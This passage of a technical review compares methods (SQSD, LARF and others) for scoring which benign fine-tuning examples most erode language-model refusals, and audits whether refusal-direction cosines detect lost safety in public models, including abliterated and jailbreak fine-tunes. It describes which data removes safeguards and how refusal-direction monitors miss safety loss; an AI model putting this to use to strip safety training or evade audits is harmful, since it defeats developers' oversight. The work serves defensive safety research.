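| Reward model | 59.82 | 14.91 | 4.55 | 13.82 | 5.45 |
| SQSD without scaling updates | 13.09 | 31.64 | 41.27 | 16.91 | 0.55 |
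| SQSD, danger direction only | 68.36 | 21.27 | 5.82 | 16.36 | 3.82 |
| SQSD, safety direction only | 27.09 | 12.00 | 12.36 | 9.45 | 6.18 |
| SQSD from less sensitive weights | 38.36 | 28.00 | 10.00 | 10.91 | 1.09 |

LARF separated the riskiest and safest groups better than SQSD did, but it put groups 3 and 4 in the wrong order. That may be noise, as each figure appears to come from one training run. When He and colleagues repeated their Dolly experiment with five random seeds, the ASR had a standard deviation of 17.4 points, far more than the six-point gap between LARF's groups 3 and 4. On AdvBench and HEx-PHI, two other sets of harmful requests, the ASR for LARF's groups fell at every step from the riskiest to the safest.

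SQSD can also perform worse on some test sets than on others. For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, the third group in the BeaverTails version had an ASR of 19% on the main test and 28% on HEx-PHI, but 76% on AdvBench, which was higher than the ASR of the group with the highest scores. The 76% may be a misprint, since nothing similar appears elsewhere.

Across three models, two datasets and two danger directions, ASR fell at every step from the group SQSD scored riskiest to the group it scored safest in ten of 12 settings. Five groups in random order would do this only once in 120 tries, so the score clearly contains information about risk. The result probably overstates SQSD's reliability a little, because in a few settings the team switched to different starting weights after its first choice gave an inconsistent ranking. No other method produced a consistent fall in more than one of six settings. LARF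 did particularly badly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the Dolly group it scored riskiest had an ASR of only 1.3%.

Wang and colleagues describe LARF's formula with plain dot products, whereas Li and colleagues use cosines. If Wang and colleagues' code also uses dot products, examples with longer activation vectors would get more extreme scores, and the comparison would be slightly unfair to LARF.

The ablations provide good evidence for scaling the updates, since the middle group was the most dangerous without scaling. The evidence for the other parts is less clear. With the safety direction alone, the only reversal is between 12.00% and 12.36%, or two answers out of 550. Starting from less sensitive weights also caused only a small reversal, of five answers, but it nearly halved the ASR of the riskiest group. The team repeated the test with several learning rates, and ASR fell from each group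 to the next every time. But at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, even the riskiest group reached only 13.9%.

Other studies support combining a danger reference with a safe one. When He and colleagues scored Alpaca examples with only the harmful gradient, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring examples gave a higher attack success rate (ASR) than fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring ones (53.1% versus 46.6%). When they added the safe gradient, the lowest-scoring examples gave 3.8% and the highest-scoring gave 66.5%. Wu and colleagues used their scores to remove the riskiest fifth of the examples before fine-tuning Qwen3-4B. ASR on HEx-PHI was 34.6% with no filtering, 37.8% with the unsafe subspace alone, and 7.6% with both the safe and unsafe subspaces. As with refusal directions, a contrast set seems to cancel features that harmful and harmless answers share.

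Figures from different teams are hard to compare because their training settings differ. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 random Dolly examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 51% on HarmBench in the LARF paper but 13% in the DataShield paper by Zhang and colleagues.

### What the high-scoring examples have in common

Many high-scoring examples have list-style answers. Li and colleagues counted between 516 and 872 of them in LARF's top 1,000 Alpaca examples, depending on the model, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 in the whole dataset. The top answers were also more than twice as long as average. Zhang and colleagues found that high-scoring Dolly examples tended to be open-ended questions and brainstorming tasks with long answers, while low-scoring ones were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied text.

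The scores may therefore partly detect a style of answer. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by grouping Alpaca examples with similar activations, without comparing them to harmful examples. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from a cluster of list-style questions damaged safety 15.7% more than fine-tuning it on the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. The difference was 16.3% in a similar experiment on Dolly, so finding risky examples does not always require a reference direction.

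Answer length alone is a poor substitute for a risk score, since Wang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between length and attack success rate (ASR). But the association with long answers shows that SQSD's original bias towards short ones was unhelpful.

Some high-scoring examples in supposedly harmless data are also visibly questionable. For example, Zhang and colleagues print a Dolly prompt about how to fake an illness to avoid school. They compared their score with the probability that each example was unsafe according to Llama Guard 3, an ordinary content classifier. The table shows the HarmBench attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the top or bottom of each ranking.

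| Ranking | Alpaca, highest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 25.0 | 84.5 | 54.5 |
| LARF | 32.0 | 86.0 | 3.5 |
| DataShield, Zhang and colleagues | 51.5 | 86.5 | 0.0 |

The classifier found dangerous Dolly examples almost as well as the specialised scores did. But fine-tuning on the examples it rated safest still raised ASR to 54.5%, so it was unreliable for choosing safe training data. On Alpaca, it was also much worse at finding dangerous examples.

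The reward model in the SQSD tests was another simple alternative, which scores the text of each example without using the internals of the model to be fine-tuned. Its average gap between the riskiest and safest groups was 43.8 points, close to SQSD's 49.9. SQSD did better mainly at ordering the groups between those extremes.

### Using scores from another model

Wang and colleagues used the BeaverTails version of SQSD to test whether scores from a small model also apply to larger ones. The table shows ASR in percent and includes, for comparison, two cases in which a model used its own scores.

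| Model and data | Source of scores | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | Qwen3-8B | 79.6 | 71.1 | 33.6 | 28.4 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | Qwen3-8B | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B | 42.6 | 27.3 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, Dolly | Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
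| Qwen3-32B, Dolly | Qwen3-8B | 28.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly, full fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B with LoRA | 10.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

In all five transfer tests, ASR fell from each group to the next, except that groups 3 and 4 tied for Qwen3-14B. The effect was small under full fine-tuning, which used a learning rate ten times lower.

Transfer from Qwen to Llama was less successful than the overall trend suggests. Qwen's scores were useful for identifying the examples most dangerous to Llama, but not for selecting low-risk data. Fine-tuning Llama on the group with the safest scores from Qwen gave an ASR of 28%, compared with 4.7% using Llama's own scores. Transfer from Llama to Qwen, on Alpaca, did not have this problem.

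Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared rankings from four models. The lists of the riskiest 20% had an average overlap of 0.42 on Dolly and 0.51 on Alpaca, measured as shared examples divided by all examples on either list. Chance would give about 0.11. The correlation between the full rankings was only 0.22 on Dolly and 0.08 on Alpaca. If two rankings overlapped this much in the top fifth but were otherwise random, the correlations would be about 0.24 and 0.29. The rankings therefore seem to match mostly on which examples are riskiest, and little or not at all on how to order the rest.

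Averaging scores over several models helps with this. The team removed the riskiest fifth of Dolly and fine-tuned Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model that was not used for scoring. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 25.2%, compared with 78.5% without filtering and 73.1% after removing a random fifth. Scoring the examples with LARF on Phi-3 itself gave 26.3%, so scores averaged over other models were at least as good.

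Filtering reduces the loss of safety but doesn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues removed the 2,000 riskiest of 10,000 Dolly examples before fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing the examples with their score lowered the HarmBench ASR from 80% to 37.5%, and choosing them with LARF lowered it to 52%, but the original model's ASR was 9.5%. Filtering may reduce usefulness only slightly. When Li and colleagues removed a fifth of the examples from coding, medical and mathematics datasets, performance on each task stayed within about one percentage point of the result with random removal. The safety gains were also small, with ASR zero to six points lower than with random removal.

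### Similarity to the original safety data

How much a fine-tuning dataset damages a model's safety may also depend on how the model originally learned to refuse. To study this, Hsiung and colleagues did their own safety training on the pre-trained Llama 2 7B. They paired harmful prompts from BeaverTails with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers and chose the 1,000 or 5,000 examples whose activations were most or least similar to those of a planned fine-tuning dataset. They trained the model on these examples mixed with UltraChat conversations, then fine-tuned it on the planned dataset.

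Models usually lost more safety when their safety examples resembled the later fine-tuning data. With 5,000 safety examples, models fine-tuned on Alpaca gave harmful answers to 44.7% of HEx-PHI requests if the examples were the most similar to Alpaca, 41.3% if they were random and 39.7% if they were the least similar. In other tests on harmless data, including one in which a 13-billion-parameter model learned to summarise conversations, the gap between using the most and least similar examples reached 10.33 points.

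The pattern had exceptions. When the team fine-tuned the 7B model on Pure-Bad after 5,000 safety examples, the version with the least similar examples was slightly more harmful (69.7% against 67.0%). With only 1,000 safety examples, random selection gave the worst result on Alpaca. If the test had about 300 requests, the score of 44.7% has a standard error of nearly three points, so a single gap of five points is weak evidence.

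This finding may be compatible with LARF, which treats similarity to refusals as a sign of safety, because the two methods measure different kinds of similarity. LARF subtracts an example's similarity to refusals from its similarity to harmful answers to the same requests, which largely cancels anything the refusals and harmful answers have in common. Hsiung and colleagues measure overall similarity, including topic and format, in a model that has had no safety training. An example could therefore resemble the safety data in topic or format while its answer was much closer to compliance than to refusal.

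The team suggests that a company offering fine-tuning could keep several safety-trained models and choose the one whose safety data least resembles a customer's dataset. The company would need the original safety data, which developers rarely publish. In the Alpaca test, the amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the fine-tuning data. Using all 7,774 safety examples reduced the share of harmful answers to 32.3%, a larger improvement than using the 5,000 least similar examples instead of the 5,000 most similar.

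## How the choice of Aegis or BeaverTails changes measured sensitivity

For every model and training set, Wang and colleagues calculated SQSD once with a danger direction from Aegis and once with one from BeaverTails, keeping the safety direction the same. Comparing the two results shows how much the source dataset matters, but for two of the three models, the team also used different starting weights for each source when computing the training updates.

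### Directional sensitivity

SQSD compares a danger direction with the update that one training example would cause, and that update depends on the weights at which it is computed. The scores worked less well at weights where movement along the direction hardly affected safety. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for weights with high directional sensitivity, which they define in two ways. On the straight line from the original weights θ₀ along a direction V, it is the slope of the Safety Score S:

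DS_linear(α) = [ S(θ₀ + (α + δ)V) − S(θ₀ + (α − δ)V) ] / (2δ)

with δ = 0.1. Fine-tuning does not keep the weights on that line, so for a fine-tuning run they compare checkpoints saved 150 updates apart:

DS_drift(t) = [ S(θ_{t+150}) − S(θ_t) ] / [ p(t + 150) − p(t) ]

where p(t) is the projection of the drift onto V after t updates. They use the first formula for the safety direction, where a high value means high sensitivity. They use the second for the danger directions, where the most negative value does.

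Early in the fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the Safety Score fell from about 5 to 4 while the projections onto the Aegis and BeaverTails danger directions both grew from 0 to about 6. The sensitivity for each direction was (4 − 5)/(6 − 0), or about −0.17 per unit of projection. The choice of dataset therefore made little difference at this stage. If the score had then fallen from 4 to 1 over two more units, the sensitivity over those units would have been −1.5, nine times as strong.

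Values from the two formulas are not directly comparable. A step of α = 1 covers the whole length of V, so dividing a linear value by ‖V‖ gives the change per unit of distance. The highest linear value for the safety direction was 2.66 in Llama 3.1 8B, 1.01 in Qwen3-8B and 0.69 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. If V were five units long in Llama 3.1, 2.66 would equal a change of about 0.53 per unit of distance.

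The drift formula is also unstable when the weights are barely moving along V. Suppose the score fell by 0.1 between two checkpoints for unrelated reasons. That would add −0.1 to the sensitivity if the drift between them were one unit, but −5 if it were 0.02 units. Drift slows as training proceeds, so this problem affects late checkpoints most. The formula also attributes the whole change in safety to movement along V, even though the weights are moving in many other directions too.

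### The most sensitive checkpoints

The table lists the five most sensitive checkpoints for each danger direction, starting with the most sensitive. Each number is the checkpoint's update count in a trial fine-tuning run on 5,000 examples. The full run lasts 6,250 updates at the stated batch size.

| Model and trial run | Aegis | BeaverTails | In both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 5850, 5250, 5700, 4200, 3150 | 5850, 5250, 5700, 4200, 3750 | 4 |
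| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 6150, 5250, 5850, 5700, 4950 | 5700, 4800, 4350, 4650, 4250 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 5550, 6000, 5850, 4950, 4350 | 5700, 4800, 4350, 4650, 5250 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 6150, 4800, 5400, 4200, 4050 | 6150, 5550, 5850, 5700, 5400 | 2 |

For Qwen3-8B, the first four checkpoints are the same and in the same order. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because both lists come from the same run and the change in the Safety Score is therefore identical. Dividing one sensitivity by the other gives

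DS_Aegis / DS_BeaverTails = Δp_BeaverTails / Δp_Aegis

where Δp is the growth in the projection between two checkpoints. If the two projections always grew in the same proportion, the lists would match completely, whether or not either direction had anything to do with safety.

By the same reasoning, the disagreement in Llama 3.1 must come from projections that grew in different proportions between particular checkpoints, unless the lists contain mistakes, which they probably do. The BeaverTails lists for Alpaca and Dolly describe separate training runs, but they begin with the same four checkpoints in the same order, and their fifth entries differ by one digit. One of those fifth entries, 4250, cannot be a saved checkpoint because it is not a multiple of 150. Part of one list may have been copied from the other.

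Every checkpoint in the table comes from the second half of training. This is consistent with the late collapse in safety, but slow drift also inflates the measure in that half. The sensitivity at update 6,150 is especially doubtful because the run ends 100 updates later, so it must have been computed over a shorter interval or from a longer run than the stated settings imply.

Wang and colleagues rank these checkpoints but do not report their sensitivities, so we can't tell from the lists whether a unit of drift along the BeaverTails direction reduces safety more than a unit along the Aegis direction. They also do not report the cosine similarity between the two directions, which would show how different they are.

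### Which source separates risky examples better

For each ranking of the training examples, the table shows the gap in ASR, in percentage points, between models fine-tuned on the 1,000 riskiest examples and models fine-tuned on the 1,000 safest. The last column is for the plain reward model, which uses no danger direction.

| Model and training data | SQSD, Aegis | SQSD, BeaverTails | Reward model |
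|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 42.5 | 68.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 38.4 | 47.6 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 62.5 | 75.1 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 41.1 | 65.5 | 54.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 43.3 | 44.9 | 44.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 38.9 | 29.8 | 18.2 |
| Average | 44.5 | 55.3 | 43.8 |

The paper's main results give only a joint average gap of 49.9 for Aegis and BeaverTails, so the separate averages here are calculated from those results. BeaverTails produced the larger gap in five of the six cases, the exception being Llama-2-7B-Chat with Alpaca. Most of its advantage came from the riskiest groups, which had an average ASR of 57.2% with BeaverTails and 49.1% with Aegis. The safest groups averaged 1.9% with BeaverTails and 4.7% with Aegis.

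The choice of dataset also determines whether SQSD beats the reward model, which is the simpler alternative. With BeaverTails, SQSD's gap was larger than the reward model's in all six cases, though by only half a point in one of them. With Aegis, it was larger in only two. Someone who had tried only Aegis might reasonably have concluded that the danger direction was not worth building.

BeaverTails ordered the intermediate groups correctly no more often than Aegis did. With each source, ASR fell at every step from the riskiest group to the safest in five of six cases. The Aegis exception was larger, with ASR rising from 21.5% in the second group to 36.4% in the third on Llama 3.1 with Dolly. The largest reversal for BeaverTails, on Llama-2-7B-Chat with Alpaca, was a difference of three answers out of 550.

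BeaverTails' average advantage of 10.8 points is also uncertain, because the six differences range from 26.2 points in its favour to 9.1 in favour of Aegis. If the sources were equally good and the cases independent, one or the other would still come out ahead in at least five of the six cases about 22% of the time. Random variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty.

### The same models on other tests

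Wang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The averages below are again calculated from the individual results.

| Test | Gap, Aegis | Gap, BeaverTails | Gap, reward model | Cases where BeaverTails beat Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 44.5 | 55.3 | 43.8 | 5 of 6 |
| AdvBench | 55.0 | 61.5 | 53.5 | 4 of 6 |
| HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 63.1 | 47.6 | 4 of 6 |

BeaverTails still gave the larger gap on average, but not in every model. In Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1, it gave the larger gap for both training sets on all three tests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Aegis gave the larger gap in five of six comparisons, including 52.3 points against 28.7 for BeaverTails on AdvBench after training on Alpaca. The three tests all use the same fine-tuned models, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

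The BeaverTails ranking also produced the suspiciously high AdvBench figure of 76.0% for Qwen3-8B on Alpaca. From the riskiest group to the safest, ASR was 70.0%, 17.7%, 76.0%, 8.7% and 2.9% with BeaverTails, and 57.1%, 24.6%, 14.6%, 7.1% and 2.7% with Aegis. If the printed 75.96% is a typo for 15.96%, ASR falls from each group to the next with BeaverTails, as it does with Aegis. Either value is possible, since each corresponds to a whole number of AdvBench's 520 requests. The figure is for the middle group, so it does not affect the gap between the riskiest and safest groups.

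The paper makes a smaller mistake with Aegis, marking its HEx-PHI ranking for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca as consistent even though ASR rises from 23.1% in the third group to 26.9% in the fourth. By the printed figures, Aegis and BeaverTails each put all five groups in the right order in 14 of 18 cases.

The choice of judge can reverse the comparison even when the test questions stay the same. On Llama 3.1 with Dolly, the safest group had a classifier-measured ASR of 13.8% under the Aegis ranking and 4.7% under the BeaverTails ranking, so BeaverTails looked better by that measure, but Aegis looked better by Safety Score (3.35 against 1.73). Across the six cases, the average gap in Safety Score was 5.7 for Aegis and 6.4 for BeaverTails, so BeaverTails had a proportionally smaller lead than it did in ASR on the main test.

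Changing the test questions can have a similar effect. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics was much less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on a set of BeaverTails requests. A comparison of source datasets that used only one of these tests could easily favour the source that resembled that test.

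### How the starting checkpoints were chosen

The danger part of SQSD needs a starting checkpoint. Only for Qwen3-8B did Wang and colleagues use the same checkpoint with both Aegis and BeaverTails. They chose update 5,850 of the Dolly run, which was the most sensitive checkpoint for either direction. In the other two models, the starting checkpoint changed along with the dataset. The Qwen3-8B results are therefore the cleanest comparison, and they favour BeaverTails.

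The starting weights can affect the gap as much as the choice between Aegis and BeaverTails does. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly with BeaverTails, starting from less sensitive weights reduced the gap from 68.7 to 37.3 points. Keeping the more sensitive weights and switching to Aegis reduced it to 42.5 points.

When the most sensitive checkpoint gave inconsistent rankings, the team sometimes used the third or fourth most sensitive instead. According to their labels, they did this in three of the 12 settings: for both Aegis and BeaverTails on Llama 3.1 with Alpaca, and for BeaverTails on Llama-2-7B-Chat with Dolly.

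The choice of starting checkpoint therefore depended partly on the outcome that the scores were supposed to predict. This makes SQSD look more consistent than it would be for someone with a new dataset, who could repeat the procedure only by fine-tuning models on the ranked groups and measuring their safety. It is less clear that the choice favoured either Aegis or BeaverTails. BeaverTails had two replacements and Aegis had one, but the paper does not report results from the rejected checkpoints.

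The entries for Llama-2-7B-Chat also contradict each other.

| Source and training data | Checkpoint used | Rank according to the list of starting weights | Rank according to the list of sensitive checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Dolly | 4050 | 1 | 5 |
| Aegis, Alpaca | 4050 | 1 | 5 |
| BeaverTails, Dolly | 5400 | 3 | 5 |
| BeaverTails, Alpaca | 6150 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the Aegis and BeaverTails lists would make both BeaverTails entries correct, since 5,400 is third on the Aegis list. But 4,050 would then be missing from the Aegis list, so a swap cannot be the whole explanation. If the published sensitivity lists are right, the team used a checkpoint other than the top one in five of the 12 settings, not three. Llama-2-7B-Chat is also the only model for which Aegis did better, so the evidence for that exception comes from the least reliable records.

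The safety part of the score has its own starting weights. For each model and training set, Aegis and BeaverTails share the same safety direction and the same value of α, so the two sources can be compared within a training set. In Llama 3.1, however, the direction comes from update 7,000 of the safety training for Dolly and from update 8,000 for Alpaca, so differences between Dolly and Alpaca may partly reflect the different updates.

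### What a controlled comparison would need

Aegis and BeaverTails differ in their requests, answers and definitions of harm, and with only two datasets we cannot tell which of these produced the difference in measured sensitivity. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) gives one sign that the choice of dataset affects results. It builds safety classifiers on several embedding models, which turn text into vectors. When the classifiers could use prompts as well as answers, the best embedding model was Llama-3 on Aegis but Qwen-Embed on BeaverTails. The paper attributes this to the different kinds of safety violation in the two datasets.

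The dataset that gives a better danger direction may not be better for other purposes. One experiment in *DataRx* used 100 safety examples from each dataset to protect a Mistral model during fine-tuning. With the paper's full selection method, the average ASR was 1.8% for Aegis and 40.2% for BeaverTails. This does not contradict the SQSD comparison, because these examples teach a model to behave safely, whereas danger directions use the unsafe parts of the datasets. Together, the two results are a reason not to call either dataset better in general.

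Label quality might also contribute. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests safety classifiers against several sets of rules, reports that BeaverTails' annotators agreed on the overall safety label only 81.68% of the time, so some of its 3,000 "unsafe" examples are probably borderline. BeaverTails usually gave the larger gap, even though such examples might be expected to weaken the direction.

A controlled comparison would start both directions from the same model weights and the same random values for the LoRA matrices. The weights should be chosen by a rule fixed before anyone sees the rankings, and should preferably come from a run on unrelated data. By update 5,850, Qwen3-8B had been through its 5,000 Dolly examples more than nine times, and some of the Dolly examples it then scored may have been among them.

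The unsafe examples from the two datasets should match in number, harm categories and answer length. Wang and colleagues matched only the number. The model that wrote the answers may also matter. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of insecure-code examples with those of harmful answers from models trained on such code, and found that the connection between them did not always hold for another model's answers.

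Matching on so many properties would leave fewer examples, but a reference model may not need 3,000. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes a defence that relies on a deliberately harmful reference model. Cutting that model's training set from 2,500 unsafe examples to 500 raised the attack success rate only from 14.3% to 15.1%, while a further cut to 250 raised it to 19.8%. If danger directions behave similarly, researchers could build several from each dataset, with 500 to 1,000 examples per direction. Comparing directions built from random samples of one dataset would show how much they vary by chance, and comparing directions built from single harm categories would show whether subject matter explains the remaining variation.

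The comparison also needs a safety direction equally distant from Aegis and BeaverTails. BeaverTails has the same lead creator as PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the safety direction, and the two probably have more similar style and definitions than either has with Aegis. SQSD subtracts the safety projection from the danger projection, so shared features would cancel more fully with BeaverTails than with Aegis. Part of BeaverTails' advantage could come from this closer match. Pairing each unsafe answer with a safe answer to the same request from the same source would treat both datasets equally.

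Reddy and colleagues used that kind of pairing when they adapted He and colleagues' gradient method to PKU-SafeRLHF. They also trained with three random seeds and reported standard errors, which would help show whether a ten-point difference is more than noise. Their own method removes the 20% of examples in a large training set whose gradients are most similar to those of unsafe PKU-SafeRLHF answers. For Qwen3 1.7B, it reduced ASR under an optimised attack from 47.7% to 37%. But they tried no other source of unsafe examples, which they list as a limitation.

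## Whether the readings agree with the fine-tuned model's behaviour

A direction is useful for measuring safety only if models whose direction changes more have also lost more safety. Experiments on models that researchers fine-tuned themselves give some support for this, since both ProCon and the method of Asif and Mohammadi Amiri lowered ASR by limiting movement along refusal directions. But an auditor usually has a finished model from someone else, with no training record and no second run to compare it with.

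### An audit of public models

Han and Takahashi tested 20 public models against the four chat (or "instruct") models they are related to. The four are Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.7 and 27 billion. The 20 include coding assistants, content-safety classifiers and models whose makers had deliberately weakened refusal. The team favoured well-documented models, so the sample does not represent public models in general.

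Each model answered prompts from 15 benchmarks, grouped into four axes: harmful requests (Safety), cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better on every axis. The Safety score, for example, is 100 × (1 − attack success rate). The loss on an axis is the instruct model's score minus the fine-tuned model's, and overall degradation is the average of the four losses.

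The team also computed a refusal direction at a middle layer of each model and measured the cosine between it and the instruct model's direction. The table shows ten of the 20 models. Separation is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the same distance in the instruct model. The last three columns are losses in points, so a negative number is an improvement.

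| Model | Cosine | Separation | Safety | Over-refusal | Average of four axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama 1B) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 14.2 | 0.8 | 14.3 |
| Pre-trained Llama 1B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 17.5 | −3.5 | 15.5 |
| code-instruct (Llama 1B) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 3.1 | −12.6 | 1.2 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama 1B) | 0.98 | 1.11 | −6.2 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen 1.7B) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
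| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen 1.7B) | 0.71 | 0.41 | −18.5 | 29.7 | 0.9 |
| LeetCoder (Llama 8B) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 13.3 | −9.2 | 8.0 |
| hh_harmful (Llama 8B) | 0.21 | 0.20 | −3.3 | 19.8 | 17.5 |
| Abliterated (Qwen 27B) | 0.57 | 0.31 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Jailbreak (Qwen 27B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 |

The cosines range from 0.18 to 1.00 among the eight models related to Llama 1B. If models with lower cosines degraded more, the rank correlation between cosine and overall degradation would be strongly negative (−1 means one ranking is the exact reverse of the other). It was −0.23 for the 12 smaller models and no stronger than 0.3 for all 20. Han and Takahashi conclude that the cosine should not be used to decide whether a model is fit for release. The cosine also did not predict which models their safety patch would help.

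Overall degradation is a poor test of a refusal measure. A model that only became less inclined to refuse would lose points on Safety and gain points on over-refusal, and the two changes would partly cancel in the average. General ability makes up another quarter of the average, and it need not depend on refusal.

Qwen3-1.7B-FC gave far fewer harmful answers than its instruct model and refused far more harmless requests, yet its average loss was only 0.9 points. Its cosine of 0.71 was a better sign of the change. The 8-billion-parameter hh_harmful model had the largest average loss of the 20 models, but its Safety score improved slightly. Its losses came from over-refusal, cyber misuse and a 31-point drop in general ability.

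The paper's tables also allow a comparison of the cosine with Safety alone, which is a better test than the four-axis average. Among the Llama 1B models, this strengthens the rank correlation from −0.45 to −0.83. But the correlation is 0.8 for the four Qwen 1.7B models, which has the wrong sign, and only about −0.2 for all 20 models. The cosine therefore still does not work as a general measure of lost safety.

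One reason is that a cosine doesn't show whether a model became more or less safe. If we rank the 20 models by the absolute change in Safety, the correlation with the cosine is about −0.5. A low cosine may therefore be a reasonable warning that a model handles harmful requests differently, for better or worse. This pattern needs testing on new models because it was found in existing data, and the four families differ in size and in the layer measured.

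The strong Llama 1B result also depends heavily on three models. Han and Takahashi measured how much one weight matrix differed from the instruct model's, and got 18.3% for the pre-trained Llama, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct. The most likely explanation is that the last two were fine-tuned from the pre-trained model. If so, their low cosines mostly reflect safety training they never had, rather than safety lost in fine-tuning. Across the other five models, the correlation is about −0.6, which is weak evidence from so small a sample.

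### When the direction stays put

The refusal directions of Sushi-Coder and LeetCoder had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.95 with the original directions. Each model still lost more than 13 points on Safety, so an auditor relying on the cosine would have passed two models that had become less safe.

The Jailbreak model's cosine had to be 1.00 because its makers trained only layers 48 to 63, while Han and Takahashi computed the direction at layer 28. Training later layers cannot change the activations at an earlier one. The model lost almost no safety, but the cosine would still have been 1.00 if it had lost all of it.

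The choice of layer matters in less extreme cases too. For several models, changing the layer, or the number of final tokens to average over, moved the cosine by about 0.5, although the model's behaviour stayed the same. That shift is more than half the distance between the highest and lowest cosines in the audit.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes direction readings from behaviour more clearly because it compares different ways of training the same models. The models learned one task after another, with or without two safeguards. The safeguards were distillation, which trains a model to keep its earlier outputs, and replay, which trains it again on stored examples.

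| Training | Refusal direction | ASR compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Turned further | Higher |
| Replay | Turned further | Lower |
| Distillation | Stayed closer | About the same |
| Both | Stayed closer | Lower |

Replay made the models safer even though their refusal directions rotated further than with distillation. Without a safeguard, the direction also rotated, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose. As in the audit, safety could either improve or worsen when the direction rotated.

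The study also removed the rebuilt direction from a Llama model after replay. The direction still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but removing it eliminated few of the refusals. The model might have been using several directions, or a single one that was easier to find at another layer, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the projection onto the rebuilt direction would be a poor indicator of whether this model refuses.

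### Total drift and drift along a direction

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that a model stays safe if its weights or activations stay close to their original values. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a Llama 3.1 8B model on harmful data while limiting its total drift.

Limiting how far the weights or activations moved did not preserve safety. In one test, the distance between the current and original weights stayed at about 0.9 while the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. In another, the average drift in activations stayed at about 35 while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Ordinary training on a harmless task, with no limits, moved the weights and activations further than in these tests.

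This is strong evidence against using total drift to measure safety, but it does not count directly against measuring drift along a refusal direction. By Pythagoras' theorem,

(total drift)² = p² + q²

where p is the movement along the refusal direction and q is the movement at a right angle to it. A total of 35 could consist of p = 0 and q = 35, or of p = 10 and q = 33.5. If the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were originally 10 units apart along the refusal direction, the second case could erase the gap without changing the total. Lu and colleagues did not report p, so their result is compatible with a large movement along the refusal direction and with none.

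Another of their experiments poses a bigger problem for danger directions. They confined the weight changes to a small random subspace, and harmful training still succeeded in every trial. Random subspaces in such a large space are nearly at right angles to one another and to any fixed danger direction, so a model can probably lose its safety with only a small projection onto the danger direction a researcher happens to have built.

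Different weight changes can have similar effects on activations near the output. Lu and colleagues propose a defence that uses this by keeping the final activations for a few harmful prompts close to their original values. Across four tasks with 10% harmful data, an average of 5.7% of answers were harmful with this defence, compared with 70.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 62.5% with Vaccine, a defence meant to make models resistant to overall drift.

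That supports measuring activations on harmful prompts at a chosen point in the model, instead of averaging over all the changes. However, the defence keeps the whole final activation from changing, so its success does not show that a single direction would be enough.

### Models that still recognise harm

Another possible measure is the separation between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studied three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, and found that separation tracked their behaviour better than drift did. After fine-tuning, WildGuard had the smallest drift of the three, but its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, and the distance between its harmful and harmless activations shrank from 11.0 to 7.9.

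A second guard model, Granite Guardian, showed the opposite pattern when trained with a protective method. Its activations still moved a long way but kept almost the same arrangement relative to each other, and its refusal rate recovered to 75%.

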